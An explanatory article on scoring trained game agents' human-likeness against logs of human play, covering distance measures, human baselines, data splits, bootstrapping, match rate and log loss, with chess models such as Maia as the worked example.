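# Scoring trained agents against recorded human choices without new preference labels

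## What the comparison measures and what recorded data can replace

In machine learning, an agent is a trained program that acts in an environment, such as a video game or a driving simulator. Developers often want to know how closely an agent's behaviour resembles that of people who did the same task. They can find out directly by showing people the agent's behaviour and asking about it, or indirectly by using existing records, such as logs of human play, information about who produced each recording, and people's past judgments of earlier agents. Reusing these records takes almost no extra work. Developers can use them to answer some questions about an agent fairly well, but the records are irrelevant to others, so it helps to define the question before computing a score.

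### The terms, on a parcel round

In an example task, a player in a simulated town has to carry a parcel on foot from a depot to a house on the far side. Early on, the street forks into three routes, all of which lead to the house. Several people have played this task with keyboard and mouse, and the game has saved every key press.

At each moment the town is in some state (where the player stands, where the carts are), and the player takes an action, such as a step or a turn. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a guide to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a numerical reward), defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to decide what to do, and notes that people in the field often write "policy" to mean the agent. A policy can be deterministic, with one fixed action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for every available action. Strictly speaking,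 the agent acts on an observation, the part of the state it can see, though the usual notation ignores this distinction.

An episode, or trajectory, is one run through the task, recorded as a sequence of states and actions, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) provides recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft. Each episode is a list of screen images paired with keyboard and mouse actions, with twenty pairs for every second of play, so these sequences can get long.

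NVIDIA's *Key Terminology*, a glossary for its training software, uses "rollout" for both the act of running a policy in an environment and the resulting record, and notes that many people use the word interchangeably with "trajectory". For comparisons with people, it is more useful to limit "rollout" to an episode that an agent produced in the simulator, as distinct from a person's episode, which comes from the log.

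The human choice distribution is how often people take each action, or produce each kind of episode, in a given task. At the fork, it is three shares that add up to one.

That leaves two kinds of label. A preference label is a person's recorded judgment that one behaviour is better, or more human-like, than another. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), which presents a training method named MAQ, shows how researchers usually collect these labels. Evaluators watch two clips and must pick one, and clips are ranked by the share of their comparisons that they win. A proxy label applies to a single episode rather than a pair, and nobody has to judge the episode because the answer is already known. The term comes from Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, where the label records whether a human player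 or an artificial agent produced the episode.

### Success, human-likeness, preference

Whether an agent delivers the parcel, whether it acts as people do, and whether people prefer what it does are separate questions. They are easy to confuse, presumably because one hopes that a good agent will do well on all three. An agent that takes every corner with no reaction time will deliver the parcel but look like no human player. Another might dawdle and miss turnings about as often as people do, and deliver late. Someone watching could prefer either of them, or neither.

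Game developers have had practical reasons to separate skill from style. *Winning Isn't Everything* (2019) treats them as separate dimensions of a game-playing agent and calls an agent "human-like" only if human players can reach its combination of the two. A highly skilled agent may fall outside that range if it relies on computing power, memory or reaction times that no person has. Devlin and colleagues separated skill from style by choosing a task, navigation through a 3D game level, partly because trained agents already reach their goals there. The remaining question was whether the agents navigated in a human way.

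Success is normally the easiest of the three to establish, since the simulator can check whether the parcel is at the door. For some tasks, though, people have to judge even success. One of the Minecraft tasks in *BEDD*, for example, is to build a house in the style of the surrounding village, and no reward function covers it. On the judging form for these tasks, Milani and colleagues asked about concrete achievements, about which player was better overall, and, as a separate question, "Which player seemed more human-like (rather than a bot or computer player)?" The "better overall" answer still mixes success and taste to some extent, because the judges were comparing how well two players completed a task.

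Human-likeness is the hardest to define. According to *CogniPlay* (2025), earlier work often defined it as behaviour that nobody can distinguish from a human's. This definition doesn't specify who or what makes the comparison. A statistic computed from key presses measures different things from those a person notices in a video, and the person may well mistake a clumsy human for a bot. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that human-likeness is not a single property, since bodies, habits of mind and cultural norms each supply criteria for it, and these criteria sometimes conflict.

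A more modest definition of human-likeness, as the closeness of an agent's behaviour to that of a stated group of people, avoids most of this. The claim has to name the group because people on their first parcel round will walk the town differently from people on their hundredth, and an agent can be close to the newcomers but far from the regulars. Whether an onlooker takes the agent for a human is a separate question about perception that only an onlooker can answer.

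### What a fresh round of judging costs

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) gives figures for live evaluation, one of the more time-consuming methods. A person joins the agent in a simulated playhouse, gives it instructions and judges how it does. Each episode lasts five minutes, and the team ran about 2,200 per agent on average, or over 180 hours of play. The team later evaluated more than 500 agents with a faster method. Evaluating all of them live would have taken some 90,000 hours.

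The Interactive Agents Team's less labour-intensive method, the Standardised Test Suite, already uses recorded data. It replays the start of a recorded session between two people, hands control to the agent at a fixed point, and has annotators mark the resulting video as a success or a failure. The team reports that this cut human hours by a factor of more than six. Annotators still have to watch 1,600 new clips for every new agent, because the agent attempts each of the suite's 160 scenarios ten times.

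Judging human-likeness from short clips takes less work, but a new agent still requires new judgments. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026) presents HiMAQ, a successor to MAQ, and closely follows the MAQ survey protocol. HiMAQ did not exist during the earlier survey, so 22 evaluators were each asked to spot the human in 24 trials and choose the more human-like of two agents in 21 more. That is 990 judgments if everyone finished, all for one new method on an existing set of tasks.

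Devlin and colleagues' first complaint is that a test with human judges needs new judgments for every iteration of an agent. Changing the reward, the network or the length of training produces a different agent, and by the time a panel reports back, the developer may be several versions past the one it judged.

Live scores from two rounds of judging some months apart are also not quite on the same scale, and more money would not obviously fix this. In the live playhouse sessions, people gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, and scores varied both between participants and for the same participant from one session to the next. Recorded data has the advantage of not changing between rounds.

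### What the existing records can stand in for

Logs of human choices are the most direct evidence of human-likeness, since the human choice distribution can be computed from them. They can be large. The human half of *BEDD* holds 361 hours of play in nearly 14,000 videos. A log also provides a baseline for success by showing how often people managed the task, but the agent's own success has to be measured from its rollouts. Logs don't measure preference, because what people did is different from what they would like to see done.

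**Known authorship** is a label already available to anyone who has both human episodes and agent rollouts. Devlin and colleagues use these proxy labels to train a classifier to tell human episodes from agent episodes. This also bears on human-likeness, but it tests only whether a classifier can find any difference between the two sets. The labels don't indicate success or preference, and every agent gets the same label, good or bad, so the labels alone can't rank two agents. A ranking can come only from how confident the classifier is about each agent, and it takes an experiment to find out whether people would agree with that ranking.

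Archived judgments are the only existing record of what people thought of an agent's behaviour, so they are the only recorded evidence of preference. Depending on the questions the judges answered, they can also be evidence of success and perceived human-likeness. *BEDD* contains 3,049 pairwise comparisons among 17 players, including a random agent and two human experts, from 273 hours of work by 65 people. The judgments cover only the players the judges saw, so applying them to a new agent requires further assumptions.

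### A fork with three routes

Suppose that people at the fork take route 1 in 50% of episodes, route 2 in 30% and route 3 in 20%. Agent A always takes route 1. Agent B takes route 1 in 45% of episodes, route 2 in 35% and route 3 in 20%. Which agent's choices are closer to the people's?

Total variation distance is one way to put a number on this. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same options, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

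$$d_{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_x |p(x) - q(x)|$$

| | People | Agent A | Difference | Agent B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Route 2 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Route 3 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Sum | | | 1.00 | | 0.10 |
| Half the sum | | | **0.50** | | **0.05** |

The halving corrects for counting every misplaced episode twice, once as a surplus on one route and once as a shortage on another. The distance then runs from 0 (identical shares) to 1 (no option in common). It is the share of an agent's episodes that would have to take a different route to match the people, which is 50 in every 100 for A and 5 in every 100 for B. The university lecture notes *Lecture 4* instead define the distance as the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of outcomes, and leave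 it as an exercise to show that the two definitions agree. They agree here. For A, the largest gap is on route 1, where the probabilities are 1.00 and 0.50, so the distance is again 0.50.

An agent that picks among the three routes uniformly at random would score about 0.17, much closer to the people than A, even though A always takes the most popular route. This is because the distance compares whole distributions, and A puts all its probability on one route. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human behaviour, scores models by the same distance and sensibly lists a uniform guesser beside them.

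Other measures can reverse the order. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) discusses a test that draws one answer from the model and one from a random person, then checks which is more typical of people. Agent A never loses this test because its route is more common than the person's in half the draws and the same in the other half. Agent B loses about a third of the time. The paper objects to relying on such a test because a model that always gives the most common human answer scores highly even though it does not reproduce the rest of the distribution.

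Total variation distance treats all options as equally different. If routes 1 and 2 run side by side and route 3 goes by the docks, taking route 2 instead of route 1 counts as much as taking route 3. The distances of 0.50 and 0.05 also don't measure whether the parcel arrives or whether anybody likes the way it travels. If route 1 is the quickest, A might be the better courier.

### Open loop and closed loop

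So far the comparison has involved one decision, at a fork that everyone reaches. A whole episode has many decisions, and an evaluator has to choose which situations to test the agent in.

An open-loop comparison records the action the agent would take in each situation that a person reached. The agent's action doesn't affect the next situation, which is again the one the person reached.

A closed-loop comparison lets the agent act for a whole episode, so its earlier actions partly determine the situations it meets. If it wanders into a courtyard that no person entered, it has to find its own way out, and the log contains no human choice to compare with its actions there.

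Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of self-driving research. Open-loop evaluation scores a policy on the states that the expert visited, and closed-loop evaluation scores it on the states that the policy itself brings about. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) uses "open-loop" differently, for an agent that fixes its whole plan after its first observation and takes no further feedback. There the term describes how the agent works rather than how it is scored.

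All of Agent A's rollouts take route 1, so a closed-loop comparison would not show how it behaves on routes 2 and 3. Half of the recorded human episodes take those routes, so an open-loop comparison would test the agent there too. Part of its score would then come from places it never goes when it acts on its own.

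## Preparing the human data and measuring how much people differ

The comparison at the fork treated the people's shares of 50%, 30% and 20% as given. In a real log, those shares come from particular players on particular days, and other players would have produced somewhat different ones. An evaluator needs to know how much the shares vary to judge whether an agent's distance of 0.05 is large or small. Most of the work of measuring that variation happens before anyone runs the agent.

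### Which people

Human skill varies so much that the choice of comparison group can decide the result. Researchers who train agents on Atari video games usually score them on a scale where a random player gets 0% and a human reference player gets 100%. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, replaced the reference player, whom they treat as a beginner, with the world records. Rainbow, a leading agent of the time, had a median of about 200% across games on the usual scale. The same trained agent had a median of 4.2% against the records, and it beat the record in two of 58 games.

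Human-likeness has no natural top group of players to aim for. A studio building opponents for newcomers, for example, needs a log of newcomers' games, even if they play badly.

The date of recording also matters, because people change how they play. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, played some opening rolls by "splitting" its back checkers when the usual choice was a riskier move called "slotting". Splitting has since become the standard human choice for three opening rolls (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019, *Leveling the Playing Field*). An agent that splits on those rolls would look unusual compared with games recorded in 1990, but not compared with recent ones.

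Incentives are easier to miss because they aren't visible in the key presses. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where many researchers recruit participants, pays per completed task rather than for time spent, so its players have a reason to hurry the parcel across town that volunteers don't have. Culture can also affect how people play, if only because people from different countries expect traffic on different sides of the street.

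It is also worth checking that the "human" data came from people. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people a sample of questions from nine tests of social and common-sense reasoning in which every question has one official answer. On average, the people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a test about supportive language they agreed 45% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so an agent with full marks on that test would answer quite differently from the people.

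Published comparisons often don't describe the human group clearly. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) examined some well-known claims that language models outperform people. They found human baselines that lacked a stated number of participants, a recruitment method or a measure of how much participants varied. One claim about image recognition used a single human annotator as its baseline.

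McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, repeat a complaint by K. Wei and colleagues that some developers claim results "above human average" without defining how expert those humans were. Their own reporting standard covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge in AI models, but its three items on human baselines suit game logs just as well:

- who the people were and how the testers recruited them
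- the people's results, with any differences between their test and the AI's
- how the testers got the people to perform

Under the standard, a developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another point of comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 against the whole standard. The reports gave many of the required details inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of them. The standard covers only reporting, so a badly chosen but fully described group would still pass. For recorded play, I would also want the game version and the number of episodes per person.

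### Whether people and agent faced the same task

Colbert and Saeedi (2022), in *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, formally state the basic condition that the person and the agent start from the same distribution of initial states and that the same action in the same state leads to the same distribution of next states. This condition covers the simulated world but not the way each player is connected to it. Canaan and colleagues list further differences, including what each side sees, how it acts, how long it has practised, and what it knows from outside the game. They conclude that a completely fair contest would require a machine essentially equivalent to a human. When comparing behaviour, however, researchers can aim to remove only the differences that would plausibly change the choices under study.

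The best-known case of a mismatched interface is *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. In private matches, AlphaStar could observe the whole map at once, except for areas the game hides from every player, and it beat two professionals. DeepMind then required it to move a camera around the map, roughly as a person does, and it lost a live match to MaNa, one of those two professionals.

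A single loss with the camera interface, against ten wins with the old one, doesn't prove that the camera made the difference. A forum thread, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, quotes DeepMind's estimate that the camera version was "almost as strong" in internal play, and one poster there argues that MaNa had adapted and knew what to expect. Even so, the two sets of results come from different tasks and shouldn't be combined into one total. The Atari case shows the effect of a mismatch more clearly, because only the human baseline changed.

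Researchers usually equalise reaction time by delaying the agent. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) delayed an agent's decisions by 230 milliseconds on average to match the reaction time of professional players. It also gave the agent and the professional the same character class and skills. Matching an average may not be enough, though. Agents for the team game Dota 2 had a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, which is nominally within human range, but one researcher cited by Canaan and colleagues thought some of the agents' interruptions and coordinated attacks looked impossible for people.

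In some easy Atari games the agent never dies, so its score grows with the time allowed, and a 30-minute limit gives six times the score of a 5-minute limit. People set the world records over several hours, so Toromanoff and colleagues removed the cap on episode length, except for a very high technical limit, before comparing agents with those records.

The mix of situations has to match as well. Cowley and colleagues had people and an image classifier sort unfamiliar computer-generated objects into classes. On hard trials, where the classes looked alike, the classifier was right 79.6% of the time and people 71.9% when each class came with five examples. With one example per class, the classifier fell to 36.7% and people stayed at 70.4%. An evaluator could therefore make either the classifier or people score higher overall by choosing the proportion of one-example and five-example trials.

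With recorded data, only the agent's side is still adjustable. Nobody can go back and give last year's players a wider view of the town. For the parcel round, the check might look like this:

| Condition | People in the log | Agent | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Street-level view | Positions of all carts | Hide whatever the screen did not show |
| Controls | Keyboard and mouse | Sets any heading exactly | Give it the same actions at the same rate |
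| Reaction time | Varies | Next frame | Add delays drawn from human reaction times |
| Instructions | "Deliver the parcel" | Reward for speed | Retrain, or narrow the claim |
| Stopping rule | Session ends after 10 minutes | Runs until delivery | Cut both at 10 minutes |

Some differences can't be fixed. For example, if people could read the street signs but the agent can't, the evaluator can either drop the episodes where signs mattered or keep them and report the difference.

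### Splitting by person, and keeping the test data out of training

A developer who trains the agent on human episodes has to keep some of them out of training for testing. Choosing these at random can inflate the agent's test score. Suppose the log holds 400 episodes, ten from each of 40 players, and the developer sets aside a random tenth. Almost every episode in the test set will come from a player who also has episodes in the training set. If one of these players always cuts the same corner, the agent can learn that habit in training and get credit for it in the test.

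Holding out whole people keeps any player from appearing in both the training and test data. With 40 players, the developer might train on 30 and test on the other ten. Splitting by episode can still show whether an agent imitates these 40 people, but not whether it resembles other people of the same kind, which is what a claim of human-likeness normally means.

Test data can leak in less direct ways:

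- A developer who compares twenty versions of an agent with the test players and keeps the closest has fitted the agent to those players, even though none of their episodes went into training.
- Settings of the measure can have the same effect. Colbert and Saeedi's test has a sensitivity parameter, $\alpha$, which an evaluator can adjust to spread agents out more clearly, and the place to adjust it is on a third group of people kept for tuning.
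- A large pretrained model may have met the records before the developer did. Ying and colleagues warn that well-known psychological tests are probably in the web text that language models learn from, and public gameplay videos raise the same worry.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting AI evaluations, calls for evaluators to explain their data partitions, held-out sets and revision controls, and to check for contamination.

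When an agent's training set is known, checking for leakage is mostly routine. The evaluator compares player identifiers and file fingerprints, then searches for near-copies under other names. When a pretrained model's training set is undisclosed, the evaluator can use unpublished records or episodes that people played after the model's training data ended. If neither is available, the evaluator should report that leakage remains possible.

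### A pool of people or one person at a time

The shares of 50%, 30% and 20% are pooled over everyone in the log, so different groups could have produced them. Every player might switch among the three routes, taking each with those probabilities. Alternatively, each player might always take the same route, with half of them on route 1, 30% on route 2 and 20% on route 3.

In the town of habits, the pooled distribution describes nobody. A route 1 regular is at a total variation distance of 0.50 from it, a route 2 regular at 0.70 and a route 3 regular at 0.80. The average over the population is

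$$0.5 \times 0.50 + 0.3 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.80 = 0.62.$$

Agent A, which always takes route 1, is at a distance of 0.50 from the pool. That is closer than the average resident, and as an individual it would be mistaken for one. Agent B, at a distance of 0.05, reproduces the town's traffic very well but doesn't behave like any individual resident. Which agent is more human-like depends on whether the claim is about one person or a population.

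When behaviour is continuous, the average can be something no person would do. If half the players pass a fountain on the left and half on the right, the average path goes through the fountain.

Ying and colleagues make the same point with "The Dress", a photograph that spread online because people disagreed about the garment's colours. Averaging all the answers suggests great uncertainty, yet each person is quite sure of what they see. In their own data, answers to some questions about irony clustered at both ends of the scale, with high confidence at each end. They also note that errors tend to be more correlated within a person than between people. They therefore recommend that a model representing one individual be consistent in the way that person is, and that the population's distribution come from combining many such models.

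An evaluator can tell the two kinds of town apart only if the log identifies the players and contains several episodes per player. Otherwise, the log can support only the claim about the population.

### Scoring people against people

To get the human-to-human baseline, the evaluator treats some of the players as if they were the agent. The evaluator divides the players at random into two groups, computes the distance between the groups with the same measure that will be used for the agent, and repeats this over many random divisions.

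This step is necessary because a perfect match may not score at the end of the scale. For example, Colbert and Saeedi's similarity score tends towards $1 - \alpha$ when both samples come from exactly the same distribution. In their simulation with $\alpha = 0.10$, two identical sources had a median score of 88.5%, so anyone who expected 100% would have reported a difference that didn't exist.

Total variation distance has the opposite habit of never quite reaching 0. Take two groups of 50 people, one episode each, all choosing with the same 50/30/20 probabilities. For a route with probability $p$, the difference between the groups' observed shares has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$, with $n = 50$ people in each group:

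- Route 1: $\sqrt{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 / 50} = 0.100$
- Route 2: $\sqrt{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 / 50} = 0.092$
- Route 3: $\sqrt{2 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 / 50} = 0.080$

Each difference is roughly normal and centred on zero, so its average absolute value is about 0.80 times its standard deviation. The three standard deviations add up to 0.272, so the absolute differences add up to about 0.217 on average, and half of that is 0.108.

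Two groups of identical people therefore differ by about 0.11 through chance alone, more than twice Agent B's true distance of 0.05. Comparing 50 rollouts of Agent B with 50 people would give about 0.12 on average, too close to the 0.11 between people to tell the two apart. Agent A, at about 0.50, would still be clearly distinguishable.

Chance distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 235 people in each group, and reducing it to 0.01 takes almost 5,900. Adding rollouts removes only part of it, because the human sample stays the same size. Even with unlimited rollouts, an agent that matched people perfectly would average a distance of about 0.08 from a sample of 50 recorded choices. The baseline and the agent's score should use equal sample sizes, or part of the gap between them will come from the difference in sample size.

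### Many episodes from few players

That calculation assumed one episode per person. Logs more often contain many episodes from each of a few enthusiasts, and episodes by the same player tend to resemble each other.

The within-player correlation, $\rho$, measures how strongly. Suppose it is 0.2 for the choice of route 1. A player picked at random takes route 1 half the time, but one who has just been seen taking it will take it again with probability $0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. That doesn't sound like much. With $n$ episodes in all and $m$ from each player, the number of independent episodes that would carry about as much information is

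$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}.$$

For 100 episodes from four players, 25 each, this gives an effective number of $100 / (1 + 24 \times 0.2) = 100/5.8$, or about 17 episodes. The standard error on the share of route 1 rises from 5 percentage points to 12. Recording the same four players for longer barely helps, because the effective number approaches a limit of $4/0.2 = 20$ as $m$ grows. A hundred episodes from 50 players, two each, would give an effective number of about 83.

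Few evaluators know $\rho$ in advance, and complex measures have no simple formula. Resampling by person (a cluster bootstrap) avoids both problems. Suppose the four players took route 1 in 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of their 25 episodes, so the pooled share is 50%.

1. Draw four players from the four, with replacement. The draw might give the first player twice, then the third and the fourth.
2. Take all the episodes of each player drawn, counting a player's episodes twice if the player came up twice.
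3. Recompute the result. Here the share of route 1 is $(80 + 80 + 40 + 20)/4 = 55\%$.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and look at the spread.

The standard deviation is about 11 points. Resampling single episodes, as if 100 different people had each played one, would give 5 points and understate the uncertainty. With only four people, even 11 points is somewhat too low, because four players can't represent the full variety of the group they came from.

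The same method works for any score. In each round, the evaluator recomputes the agent's distance from the resampled people and records how much it changes. When dividing players for the human-to-human baseline, the evaluator also has to keep all of a player's choices in the same group. Four people are too few for a reliable baseline, because they divide into two pairs in only three ways, and the gap between the pairs on route 1 is 40, 20 or 0 points depending on the division.

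### Putting the baseline into the score

A distance of 0.12 means little to a reader who doesn't know that people differ by 0.11. The anchored score builds the baseline in:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{d_{\text{agent}} - d_{\text{human}}}{d_{\text{random}} - d_{\text{human}}}$$

The distances $d_{\text{agent}}$, $d_{\text{human}}$ and $d_{\text{random}}$ measure how far the agent, other people and an agent that acts at random are from the human data. An agent as close to people as they are to each other scores 1, and one only as close as the random agent scores 0. The formula simplifies to $(d_{\text{random}} - d_{\text{agent}})/(d_{\text{random}} - d_{\text{human}})$, which has the same form as the Atari score, with distances in place of game points.

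The table below gives distances at the fork, where the random agent takes each route a third of the time. The left half gives average distances when each side has 50 episodes, and the right half gives the true distances, which we would get with unlimited data.

| | Distance, 50 a side | Score | True distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.108 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent B | 0.119 | 0.87 | 0.050 | 0.70 |
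| Random agent | 0.194 | 0 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Agent A | 0.500 | −3.6 | 0.500 | −2.0 |

Agent B's score drops from 0.87 to 0.70 although neither its behaviour nor the people's has changed. With small samples, chance differences between people hide part of the agent's real difference from them, so a good agent scores too high on a short log. Two anchored scores are comparable only if they use the same people, measure and sample sizes.

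Agent A's scores show that the scale has no lower limit. *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* applies the formula to simulated robot hands, with only two or three held-out human episodes per task, and reports scores as low as −1.10. Negative values are informative for one task but awkward to average over several, because a task with a small denominator can outweigh the rest. On the usual Atari scale, for example, Rainbow's mean was 800% and its median 200%.

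The denominator is small whenever random behaviour is nearly as close to people as people are to each other. This happens in the town of habits if we compare single residents instead of pools. Two residents picked at random are 0.62 apart on average, and the random agent is 0.667 from every resident, so the denominator is only 0.047. Agent A is 0.50 from a resident on average, because half of the residents are route 1 regulars. Its score is $(0.667 - 0.50)/0.047$, or about 3.6.

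So an agent that scores −2.0 against the pooled population scores 3.6 against individual members of that population, and both numbers are calculated correctly. A score above 1 can mean that the agent always makes the most common choice, as Agent A does, or that the test records leaked into its training. It doesn't mean that the agent is more human than people. Printing the three distances beside the score takes one extra line and shows readers how large the gap was between people and chance.

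## Comparing choices one decision at a time

At the fork, every player faced the same choice from the same spot, so an evaluator could count how many took each route. Most decisions in a log come from situations that probably only one player has met, such as being halfway down a side street with a cart coming and four minutes left. The log holds a single human choice for each of these situations, which is too little to show how players' choices would be distributed. But an evaluator can check how much probability the agent gave to that choice, and average the result over thousands of such decisions.

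The open-loop comparison does this in four steps:

1. Put the agent in a recorded situation, including anything it would need to remember from earlier in the episode.
2. Read off the probability it gives to each available action, without carrying any of them out.
3. Compare those probabilities with the action the person took.
4. Go to the next recorded situation.

When choices are compared one decision at a time, an agent with a memory always works from the person's earlier choices rather than its own, which makes the test easier than acting alone.

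### What match rate rewards

The simplest score is the match rate, the share of recorded decisions in which the agent picks the action the person picked. At the fork, Agent A always takes route 1, so it matches the 50% of people who take it too. Agent B spreads its choices almost as people do. Multiplying the people's share of each route by B's gives a match rate of

$$0.5 \times 0.45 + 0.3 \times 0.35 + 0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.37$$

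or 37%. An agent that copied the human shares exactly would match 38%, so A beats a perfect copy by 12 percentage points.

Match rate favours an agent that always takes the most common human action, however varied people's choices are. The expected match rate, $\sum_x p(x)\,q(x)$, is an average of the human shares $p$ weighted by the agent's probabilities $q$, so it is highest when the agent puts all its probability on the action with the largest share.

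Evaluators can also skip the random draw and use the agent's most probable action. Agent B's most probable route is route 1, so B now scores 50% as well. Any agent that gives route 1 the highest probability gets the same score, whether that probability is 34% or 100%. *UniMaia* (2026), which presents a chess model steered by written prompts, reports both versions, using "top-move accuracy" for the most probable move and "expected accuracy" for the probability given to the human's move. In papers that report only "accuracy", the term usually means accuracy based on the most probable action.

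### Log loss and its floor

Log loss uses the probabilities themselves. For $N$ recorded decisions, where the person in situation $s_i$ took action $a_i$, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln q(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Lower is better. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Agent A gave zero probability to routes 2 and 3, and minus the logarithm of zero is infinite. Half the people took those routes, but a single one would have been enough. Agent B's log loss is

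$$-(0.5 \ln 0.45 + 0.3 \ln 0.35 + 0.2 \ln 0.20) = 1.036 \text{ nats}.$$

Even a perfect copy of the people can't reach zero, because nobody knows which route the next person will take. Its log loss is the entropy of the human choices, $H(p) = -\sum_x p(x) \ln p(x)$, which comes to 1.030 nats here. The rest of an agent's log loss is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the human distribution to the agent's:

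$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}, \qquad L = H(p) + D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so an agent minimizes its log loss by giving each action the probability that people take it.

| | Match rate, drawn action | Match rate, most probable action | Log loss (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
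| Perfect copy | 38% | 50% | 1.030 | 0 |
| Agent B | 37% | 50% | 1.036 | 0.006 |
| Random agent | 33% | 33% | 1.099 | 0.069 |
| Agent A | 50% | 50% | infinite | infinite |

Unlike total variation distance, KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. With A first and the people second, it is finite, at $\ln(1/0.5) = 0.69$ nats. That order penalises an agent for doing things people rarely do, but hardly penalises it for leaving out things they often do. Log loss corresponds to the order with the people first.

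Log loss is also sensitive to rare surprises. If an agent gives one human action a probability of one in a million, that decision adds 13.8 nats to the total, as much as 13 ordinary decisions at the fork. This large penalty is reasonable when the agent has missed something people really do, but less so when the person pressed a key by accident. An evaluator should therefore look at the worst few decisions before drawing conclusions from a bad average.

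### Agents that output one action

Many agents output only an action, not probabilities. If the agent acts partly at random, the evaluator can run it many times in the same situation and count how often it takes each action, adding a small amount to every count so that none is zero.

That doesn't work for a deterministic agent like A. The usual fix is to assume that it picks a route at random with some small probability $\varepsilon$, but $\varepsilon$ then determines most of the score. Agent A's log loss is 2.86 nats with $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and 2.06 with $\varepsilon = 5\%$. The best value is $\varepsilon = 75\%$, which gives route 1 a probability of 50% and the others 25% each. Agent A's log loss is then 1.040, almost as good as B's, but most of the improvement came from fitting $\varepsilon$ to the human data.

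Once the evaluator fits $\varepsilon$ to the human choices, a deterministic agent's log loss depends only on its match rate and the number of options, so it adds no information. It is better to report the match rate instead, along with which human actions the agent never picks. *UniMaia* takes a similar approach and gives expected accuracy only for models that output proper probabilities.

An agent trained on reward may also output probabilities, but its training doesn't match them to how often people choose each action. If they are far too confident, an evaluator can flatten them using a single constant (a temperature) fitted to the choices of the people kept for tuning. The evaluator should report the score before and after this adjustment.

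### Chess engines and models of chess players

Chess is the best-studied case, because people play huge numbers of recorded games online and every player has a rating. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) used games from the website Lichess, where the average rating was then 1525. They built nine test sets for players rated from 1100 to 1900, each with about 500,000 positions. They excluded the first ten moves of each game (five per player), which people often play from memory, and any move made with under 30 seconds left on the player's clock.

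The first engine tested was Stockfish, which searches ahead through possible continuations and matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Chess websites make Stockfish easier to beat by limiting how far ahead it searches, but the weakened versions didn't resemble weak players. The version with the deepest search was the best match even for fairly weak players, and every version matched strong players more often than weak ones.

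Leela, a chess engine that learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46% of human moves. Each version of it matched about the same share at every human rating. One version, for example, matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained the same kind of network as Leela's on human games. The result, Maia, is a set of nine models, each trained on 12 million games from one rating band. Each model did best on players rated close to those it had trained on, with peak match rates ranging from about 51% to 53%. Look-ahead search makes an engine stronger, but adding even a short search lowered Maia's match rate by 5 to 10 percentage points.

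*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine models with one that takes both players' ratings as input. The paper also compared all the systems on the same positions, with the players in three skill groups. For Leela and the original Maia, the table gives the best version for each group.

| Players | Stockfish, deepest search | Leela | Original Maia | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
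| Skilled (up to 1600) | 36.9% | 40.5% | 51.5% | 51.7% |
| Advanced | 39.8% | 44.5% | 52.6% | 54.2% |
| Master | 44.6% | 48.7% | 53.2% | 53.9% |

Leela's match rate is 11 points below the original Maia's on the weakest group of players and 4.5 points below on the strongest. Strong players find the good move more often, so an engine that plays only good moves matches them more often. The Maia model trained on 1100-rated players matched only 45.9% of the masters' moves, fewer than Leela did. Match rate against skilled players therefore partly measures the agent's skill, and an evaluator who tests only on experts may mistake a strong agent for a human-like one.

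Maia-2's match rate is less than two percentage points higher than the original Maia's, but it also cut perplexity from 4.67 to 4.07. (Tang and colleagues label these figures "bits", but perplexity has no unit.) Perplexity is the exponential of log loss, so the log loss fell from about 1.54 to 1.40 nats. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing evenly among four moves.

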